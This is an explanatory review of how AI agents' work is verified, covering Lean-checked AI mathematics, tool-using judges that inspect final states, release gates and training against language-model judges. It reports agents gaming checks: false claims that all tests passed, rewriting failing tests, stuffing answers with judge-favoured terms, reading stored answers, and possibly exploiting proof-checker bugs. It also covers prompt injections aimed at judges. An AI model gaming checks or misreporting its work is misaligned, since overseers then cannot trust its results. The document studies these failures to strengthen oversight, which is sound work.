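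*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, applied this distinction to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. None of the three had Lean code. Xena considers Lean code important evidence, but recommends some tests first if an AI wrote it. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

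Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists the post's four questions for any proof described as checked in Lean. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics.

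OpenAI's release shows why the first question matters. According to a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did, just as the shop's developer might take 12 passing tests for 140.

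The code can also contain a different proof from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, Lean's kernel has confirmed the proof in the code but has not checked the one in the paper.

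People can also disagree about which statement a problem calls for. OpenAI's Lean proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, prompted such a dispute. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem accepts only if the solver also proves further properties. The kernel can't resolve this disagreement, because it checks only the proof, not whether the statement is the right one.

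For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was much easier to check. Alpöge used a one-line definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Xataka reports that a separate tool confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A mathematician therefore has to understand one line and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines of proof.

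The fourth question remains, because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

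The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share faults. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that is itself formally verified, and mathematicians used it on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Formal proof is harder to apply to an agent's everyday work. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. A language model writes down what must be true before and after each step, and Lean checks that the earlier steps provide what each later one needs. When the tasks were fixing software and answering questions about research papers, plans that passed performed about 12% better on average than plans that failed.

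However, the proof assumes that the model carries out every step as intended. After the run, the system tests that assumption with Lean and ordinary programs where it can, and uses a language-model judge for conditions stated only in words. If the shop's agent had such a plan, Lean could prove that the step "run all the tests" comes before "report success", but not that the agent actually ran all 140 tests.

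## Judges that inspect the results themselves

A judge with tools can run all 140 of the shop's tests itself, whatever the agent ran or reported. It can also open files and query the database, so its verdict doesn't have to depend on the transcript.

### From a list of requirements to a verdict

Suppose the shop gives such a judge the developer's request and a copy of the changed code. The judge first lists what must be true if the work is correct: entering a discount code twice must give the right total, and everything that worked before must still work. It then chooses its checks. It places a test order with the code entered twice, looks up what else uses the changed function, and runs the full set of tests. The order total is right, but two refund tests fail. The judge records both results and rejects the change.

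You and colleagues write this process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is all the information the judge has at step t. The judge's policy π uses it to choose an action aₜ, such as running the tests. The tool Ω returns a result oₜ, and the update u adds that result to the judge's information. After the last step, T, the function g converts this information into the verdict ŷ. The same action can return different results in the broken shop and the repaired one, so the verdicts can differ even if the transcripts match.

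In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) built a judge that must review recorded runs in roughly this order. Before it can see any evidence, it must submit a plan that names the harms to check for. It can then view screens, compare the screens from two steps, and read the files that were on the machine at the start. It records each finding as confirmed, ruled out or impossible to determine, and cites the steps that support it. It can also investigate any harms it comes across that weren't in its plan.

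A list of checks that covers only the request is too short, because an agent can do what the user asked and also something the user didn't want. Judges in the study by Lù and colleagues identified unwanted side effects less often than any other kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a run in which the agent sent an unrequested message to a company-wide channel. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs its judge to check for tool calls beyond those the task needed, and to trust tool results and database changes but not the agent's own claims.

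### From Agent-as-a-Judge to the 2026 surveys

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave the approach its name. In the study, three coding agents attempted 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images in a certain folder. Three experts decided which requirements each agent had met, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The tool-using judge mapped the project's files, located those relevant to a requirement, read them and gave a verdict. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the experts' consensus when the judges did not receive the agents' transcripts.

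| Coding agent | Judge without tools | Judge with tools | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

These are raw agreement rates. OpenHands met 42.9% of the requirements, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the consensus 57% of the time, almost as often as the judge without tools. That judge found that OpenHands had met only 11.5% of the requirements, so most of its errors were false rejections. The comparison with single experts is slightly unfair to the tool-using judge, because those experts helped form the consensus.

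Zhuge and colleagues also added the judge's abilities one at a time. When it could only answer questions about a requirement, its agreement on OpenHands was 65%. Adding a map of the project raised that to 76%, reading files to 82%, and locating the relevant files to 90%. The final version left out a memory of earlier verdicts, which let one mistake lead to the next, and a planning module, which made the judge unstable. Judging all three agents cost about $31 and took two hours, whereas the experts had spent 86.5 hours, worth about $1,300 at $15 an hour.

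A January 2026 paper by You and colleagues described the field as moving from intuition to execution. It divided judges into those that follow a fixed procedure, those that choose their next step from earlier results, and those that also revise their own criteria. The stricter November version requires at least one step that gathers evidence, tests something specific or reconsiders a judgement in light of another check. Having several copies of a model vote under different job titles doesn't qualify.

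The November survey also compared five such judges with three models trained to reason about answers without tools. You et al. found no consistent advantage for the five judges, and on one of the three benchmarks, only one of them clearly beat the simpler models. But these benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, with no files or databases to inspect, so they hardly test a judge's ability to check an agent's work with tools.

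### The same model with and without access

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 155 tasks where there was something to inspect, with 516 runs covering web research, files, databases and office programs. For all but the web research, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment and let the judge examine the result. Two models judged the runs both with and without tools.

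The table shows F1 scores in percent. Precision here is the share of accepted work that was correct, and recall is the share of correct work that the judge accepted.

| Kind of task | GPT-5-mini, reading only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
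| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task. They helped least with databases and most with presentations, perhaps because the effect of a database command is easier to tell from a transcript than the effect of a mouse click. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without them, which averaged 75.1.

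The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts everything would score 66.7 if half the work is correct. That is higher than either model's average without tools and not far below what they reached with tools. F1 also doesn't show the catch rate. A majority vote of six language models supplied the ground truth for the broad web searches, so some of those labels may be wrong.

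Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction raised its scores, especially when it had started with very few. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.0 with medium reasoning and 73.8 with high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with reasoning than without it. The gains from tools were more consistent than in the study by Lù and colleagues, though two models are too few to be sure. The reason may be that the tools in AJ-Bench could return facts that were not in the transcript, instead of only searching a recording.

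### Transcript, final state or both

When a judge with both a transcript and tools scores better, it is unclear which one helped. Setia and colleagues separated the two in a study of harm, such as stolen files or altered payment details. Within each set of tasks, they kept the judge model, the definition of harm and the reasoning setting the same and varied the evidence. A transcript judge read the request, the tool calls and the agent's final message. A state judge had read-only tools for inspecting the agent's environment but could not see the transcript. A combined judge had both the transcript and the tools.

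The runs came from three sources. Two were sets of tasks in which an agent worked with files or a browser, and a separate program inspected the environment to check whether harm had occurred. The third was OS-Harm, a collection of 150 recorded runs of a computer-use agent, which people had labelled harmful or harmless.

The transcript judge and the state judge both gave a verdict on 127 harmful runs. They both caught the harm in 66 of these runs, only the state judge caught it in 33, only the transcript judge caught it in 10, and neither caught it in 18. The table also includes the combined judge and a rule that reports harm if either separate judge does. The last column gives false alarms on the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs.

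| Judge | File harms caught (of 44) | Browser harms caught (of 22) | OS-Harm harms caught (of 61) | All harms caught (of 127) | False alarms (of 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 30 | 5 | 41 | 76 (60%) | 6 |
| State | 39 | 21 | 39 | 99 (78%) | 14 |
| Combined | 40 | 20 | 42 | 102 (80%) | 14 |
| Either of the two separate judges | 41 | 21 | 47 | 109 (86%) | 15 |

The transcript judge did worst in the browser. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, but the transcript recorded only that it had written a card. Setia and colleagues also give an invented example in which an agent sends a slide deck to the group the user named. The transcript looks routine, but the group's membership list, which only the state judge can query, includes someone outside the company. How a transcript describes an agent's work can also sway a judge that reads nothing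 else, though the study's test of this was too small to be conclusive.

Part of the difference between the judges may be due to effort, because the transcript judge answered in a single call while the state judge could investigate over many steps. In OS-Harm, the state judge had the original files and recordings of the screen throughout the run, but not a live computer, and the transcript judge had a description of the final screen. The samples are small, with only 22 harms in the browser and one agent model per source, and nobody repeated the judgments to check whether the verdicts were stable.

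### Why two verdicts caught more than one

Under the either-judge rule, a catch by one judge stands whatever the other one concludes. *ScopeBench* uses the same rule to combine a program with a judge:

Ŷ = M + (1 − M)J

M is 1 if the program has verified a violation, and J is 1 if the judge reports one. When M is 1, the final label Ŷ is also 1, even if the judge misses the violation. A combined judge weighs the two kinds of evidence itself, so it can miss a violation by using one kind to explain away the other. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge reported none, even though it had the same tools and also the transcript.

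The combined judge also made fewer checks, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run over the 150 OS-Harm runs, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Both judges had the same budget, so the combined judge was not forced to stop earlier. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops looking for evidence itself.

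The drop in checks is far too large to be chance, but its effect on the verdicts is less clear. Some of the state judge's extra calls may have gone into finding information that the transcript would have supplied. The paper's abstract reports that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but its tables show this only for the browser, where the difference was one run. Overall, the combined judge caught three more harms than the state judge. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on half of OS-Harm, the state judge caught 18 of 30 harms, the combined judge 23, and the either-judge rule 25.

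The either-judge rule also has two chances to catch each harm. A fairer comparison would run the combined judge twice and accept a catch from either run, but the study did not do this. The two judges' misses were not independent, even though the judges saw separate evidence. In OS-Harm, they missed 14 of the same harms, about twice as many as independent misses would produce. The correlation between their misses was about 0.5, similar to the correlation between leading models from different developers. On the file tasks, it was about 0.2.

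The either-judge rule catches more harmful runs but also raises more false alarms. In OS-Harm, the transcript judge caught 67% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones. The either-judge rule caught 77% and wrongly flagged 17%, so the gap between the two rates stayed at 60 percentage points. If 5% of runs were harmful, the transcript judge would flag 10% of all runs, and about a third of those flags would be right. The either-judge rule would flag 20%, and about a fifth would be right. Using the either-judge rule instead of the transcript judge would reduce the share of harmful runs among those approved only from 1.8% to 1.4%.

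The state judge was more clearly useful on the file and browser tasks, where it caught 27 harms that the transcript judge missed and raised no false alarms. Per OS-Harm run, it cost 3.6 cents with a cheap DeepSeek model and 51 cents with GPT-4.1, while the combined judge cost 2.1 cents and 27 cents with the same models.

A team can also have a person review only the runs on which the judges disagree. In OS-Harm, the two separate judges agreed on 84% of runs, so a person would have to review about one run in six. Of the shared verdicts, 15% were wrong, compared with 20% when the either-judge rule was applied to every run. The person would still not see the harms that both judges missed.

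This only works if the judges reach their verdicts separately. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, falsely told judges with tools that an earlier review had reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judge models and five sets of tasks, this reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed review. These two models also reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps.

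Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rely on its own evidence cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the false review prompted the judge to correct, from 30% to 12%. ScopeBench avoids the problem by withholding the program's result from its judge.

### What separate evidence requires

Having tools doesn't guarantee that a judge's evidence is separate from the agent's account. If the shop's judge asks the agent to paste in the test results, or reads a log that the agent writes, the agent still controls what the judge sees. The judge needs to read the files and the database directly. Setia and colleagues enforced this separation in software by never passing the transcript to the state judge, rather than asking the judge to ignore it.

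Read-only access keeps the judge from damaging the evidence, but it rules out useful tests such as placing an order in an online shop. For those, the judge needs its own copy of the shop. *WeaveBench* (2026) starts its judge in a new process for every case, with a separate workspace and history, so nothing from one case can influence the next.

The judge also needs a trustworthy record of how things were before the agent started. In one of the file tasks, the agent deleted some documents, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, the study counted suspicious entries in a network settings file as harm by the agent. The state judge reported that the entries had been there from the start, and the study's own records suggest that it was right. The shop's judge would likewise need to know whether the two refund tests were already failing before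 the agent started, so someone has to save the original code and test results where the agent can't change them.

How much separate evidence reveals also depends on who chooses the checks. The file tasks came with fixed checks of the final state, which caught only 8 of the 44 harms, while the state judge caught 39. Setia and colleagues had varied how the agent caused each harm, for example by having it save a stolen file under a different name, so the low figure was partly by design. It still shows why a judge should be free to look beyond the checks it is given. Fixed checks cost less to run and give the same result every time, so the researchers suggest running the judge once over a set of tasks and turning whatever it finds into new fixed checks.

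The judge also needs a way to report that it couldn't find the evidence. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, and all 26 were harmless. It raised no false alarms in the browser, but it gave verdicts on only 27 of the 53 harmless runs there. A team that treated a missing verdict as a warning would have had to review the other 26. When a judge reports a fault, it should point to the evidence. *ScopeBench* accepts a violation verdict only if it cites the exact tool call and the rule that the call broke.

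### Harms that the final state doesn't show

Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were OS-Harm runs in which the agent followed an instruction it should have refused but changed nothing on the computer. Three of those instructions came from prompt injections. ScopeBench counts a forbidden tool call as a violation even if the target returns an error, but a failed attempt leaves no trace, so a judge that inspects only the target might find nothing wrong. If the shop's agent sent customers' addresses to an outside company, the shop's database would not change.

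Other harms leave a trace only after the state judge has inspected the results. In one of the file tasks, the agent installed a program to record what a user typed, but the program had not yet taken effect at the time of the inspection. The combined judge detected both this harm and the deletion of the documents.

The final state is also partly the agent's own work. If the shop's agent had rewritten the two refund tests so that they passed, a judge that ran all 140 tests in the agent's copy would see 140 passes, so it would have to run the saved originals instead. Files can also contain prompt injections, and You and colleagues warn that access to databases, websites and other tools exposes judges to them. The judge built by Setia and colleagues has instructions to treat anything it finds on the machine as evidence and never as a command. It could fail to follow them, whereas the agent can't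 change the result of a simple pass-or-fail test by arguing that its work is correct.

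## What happens after the verdict

Suppose the shop's judge runs all 140 tests and records the two refund failures. This helps customers only if the finding leads to a failing score, the score blocks the change, and the agent then repairs refunds without breaking anything else. Any of these steps can fail.

### A gate that ignored the judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) traced findings through the software around a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Customers chat with the agent, which fills a cart and should place the order only after they explicitly confirm it. For the tests, a program generated conversations of five to nine customer turns, called rounds, with a Singapore coffee brand.

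A judge read each round and gave a pass or fail in three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate then passed or failed the round. An analyst read the full conversations and tool calls to establish the ground truth.

In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate failed none of the rounds, although the analyst confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the gate reportedly caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that the analyst found (22%). Judging by how the rounds are numbered, this batch is part of the 100, so the two catches probably came from a list of low-scoring cases that the software keeps for later tests, rather than from the gate.

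The gate's results leave out much of what the judge noticed. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, none of which caused a failure. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as about order confirmation or cart contents.

One reason is that the rubric had no category for most of these defects. Of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed across all batches, 15 involved keeping track of the order, respecting safeguards, recovering from a change of direction, or safety matters such as allergies. None of the rubric's three categories covers these, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. A manager who saw only the category totals would conclude that the agent had a tone problem.

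The other reason is that the gate did not use the quality scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note. A more accurate judge would not have changed these results.

In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, then says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The cart already contains dairy items, so the agent should check them against the allergy before placing the order. A polite confirmation might look fine to someone who hasn't read the earlier turns. The judge recorded the case under brand voice, and the conversation passed.

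Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories, letting defects in them fail a round, and showing the judge how the cart changes between turns. They haven't tested any of this. Having the gate act on the existing notes might block too much, because the judge wrote notes on 57% of the rounds and nobody confirmed the notes individually. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80 rounds, at least one of them saw a defect in only 16 (20%). If that sample was typical, neither person would have seen a defect in at least about 65% of the rounds with notes. Some of those notes may describe real defects that both people missed, but a gate that acted on every note would probably stop many good orders, much as Im's gates blocked valid requests.

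The study covers one product and one coffee brand, and the researchers work at Lumivate, apparently the company behind the agent. The generated conversations included more difficult cases than real customers would produce. The counts are also small, so 2 of 9 is compatible with a true catch rate from 6% to 55%, and the count of 23 defects comes from one analyst's review. The missing connection between the judge and the gate is more certain than these percentages, because the researchers confirmed it in the code.

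### When a correct rejection doesn't help

If a rejection does block the work, someone usually sends it back to the agent for revision. Let s be the share of caught faults that the revision repairs, and h the share of falsely rejected correct work that it breaks. With d, c and f as before (the faulty share, the catch rate and the false-rejection rate):

change in the share of correct work = d × c × s − (1 − d) × f × h

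Suppose 30% of the work is faulty, a judge flags 60% of the faulty work and 10% of the correct work, and revision breaks 30% of the correct work that was flagged. If revision repairs half of the flagged faulty work, the share of correct work rises from 70% to about 77%. If it repairs only a tenth, the share falls slightly below 70%, even though the judge is the same.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens between criticism and revision on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. It compared two arrangements of gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline, one copy planned, a second solved the problem and a third reviewed the answer, but the solver could keep its answer despite the review. In the group discussion, three copies worked on a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved. Both arrangements could try again if a separate evaluator marked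 the submitted answer wrong.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after the reviewer's criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, but its solver kept its old answer two-thirds of the time when the reviewer's criticism was useful. The solver also tended to keep correct answers when the reviewer wrongly criticized them.

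When the solver was required to acknowledge each criticism, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful criticism, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%, because it could acknowledge a warning and still keep its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working text raised the share solved to 86.3%. But the solver changed its answer after only 22.7% of useful criticism, less often than in the original pipeline, so ignored criticism can't fully explain the pipeline's lower accuracy.

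The group discussion also used about 50% more tokens, and requiring everyone's approval makes a change after criticism more likely. When Yang and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with Gemma 3 models, the group again acted on much more of the useful criticism, but the overall ranking of the arrangements changed.

An agent that does change its answer may only replace one mistake with another, as many did in Tanveer's classification of rejections. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied changed answers in 14 combinations of model, question set and method. It used five models from 2024 and 2025 and questions in mathematics and science. Either three copies of a model debated for five rounds, or one copy reviewed its own answer. Between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The paper counts any changed answer as a "detection",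 whether or not a model had identified an error.

Revision may do no harm even when most of the changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from a difficult mathematics contest, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

The paper also reports that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a correct answer, but some of its results don't fit that figure. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, about 43 of the 126 answers it changed were right after the change. If nearly all the changes had started from wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by about 7 percentage points. It fell by 2 points, so the reviews must also have changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

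### When the agent learns what the judge accepts

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers use its verdicts to improve the agent. Suppose 1% of the shop agent's attempts contain a trick, such as a confident but false claim that all tests passed. The judge accepts 95% of these attempts and 60% of all others. If the agent is trained in rounds to imitate the attempts the judge accepted, the ratio of attempts with the trick to those without it grows each round by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. After ten rounds, half of the attempts contain the trick, and after twenty, 99% do. The agent appears to be improving because the judge's approval rate has risen from 60% to 95%.

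Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, observed a similar effect in real training. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program checked the final numbers against the key only to measure accuracy. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the key, approval didn't outpace accuracy, so the cause was the reward from the judge, not the training method.

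Using several judges did not solve the problem. One panel had three models from different families and accepted an answer only if all three did. It passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen model outside the panel was also misled more often.

The same thing can happen without training if a team generates many attempts and keeps the one the judge prefers. With one program per coding problem, a small Qwen judge overestimated the share that would pass the tests by 20 percentage points. When it chose its preferred program from 16, it overestimated by 59 points, although the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

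How far a judge can overestimate depends on how much of the work is wrong:

approval rate − share of correct work = d × (1 − c) − (1 − d) × f

This can never exceed d. Zhou had kept d high by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the judge overestimated by only about 9 points afterwards. The effect doesn't always occur at low accuracy either. It appeared in three of five training runs with a Gemma model.

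Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing helped most. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer, and its verdict served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but it could solve 93% of the problems, far more than the model in training was allowed to. On coding problems, writing an answer first made the smallest judge overestimate slightly more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also works only when a program can compare the answers, which isn't possible for the shop's bug fixes.

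A better judge can reduce the problem, but a model can still exploit gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge awarding credit for each criterion in a rubric. Three stronger models then checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

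Even with the better judge, the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Strong judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original, whose answers were more concise and factually correct. These comparisons rely on other language models rather than ground truth, but they suggest that omitting a category from a rubric can hide faults and may also lead training to favour answers that neglect that category.

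Training against a language-model judge doesn't always go wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain decisions made by access-control rules. A program can calculate exactly which facts determined each of these decisions. One flawed checker rewarded explanations for naming enough facts without penalising irrelevant ones. The model learned to list more facts, and the checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

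With a Claude Haiku model as the judge, the true score rose to 0.87, the same as with the exact reward. This judge rarely scored the worse of two explanations higher, and training depends mainly on which attempts score higher. But the judge only had to identify the facts that an explanation cited, while a program determined whether they mattered. The result also comes from a single training run.

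### Checks that the judge cannot override

Developers can also optimise an agent by rewriting its instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems that do this automatically, mostly for agents that review contracts. A language model proposes new instructions, and the system keeps them if the score improves. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure, including these four:

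- A system that was tuning a judge's instructions replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software gave everything a default rating of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the broken instructions.
- A software bug had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly objected and lost marks for it, so the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.
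- New instructions told an agent to fill its explanations with terms that the judge favoured. Its score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it found defects no more precisely than before.
- Agents found stored answers in their workspace and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, the same agent instructions scored 68.1%.

Wahi's later design runs fixed checks before a language model reviews each proposed change. The checks limit the number of edits, search for instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirm that software can still read the new instructions. The model can reject a change that passes these checks but can't approve one that fails them. After an approval, the system reruns the evaluation and restores the old instructions if the pass rate falls. Some test suites also include a case whose reference answer no honest agent would give, so a perfect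 score triggers an investigation.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds of changes. In six of them, the reviewer had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count overstates what the fixed checks stopped, because it includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says the system adopted and only a human audit caught. Wahi also used a single family of models and did not run the system without the checks, so we can't tell how much the checks improved the results.

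A fixed rule can also fail when the score it uses is wrong. Deleting the tax rules raised the pass rate because the label was wrong, so a rule that restores old instructions only when the pass rate falls would have kept the deletion. In the suites with free-form answers, a language-model judge still decides which cases pass. The model that writes the changes gets up to three attempts and retains the reviewer's earlier objections, so it can tailor its changes to the reviewer. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit that reviewer better.

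The shop could apply the same order of authority by blocking any change that fails one of the original 140 tests, even if the judge approves it. The judge could still reject a change that passes every test, such as one that copies card numbers into a log file.
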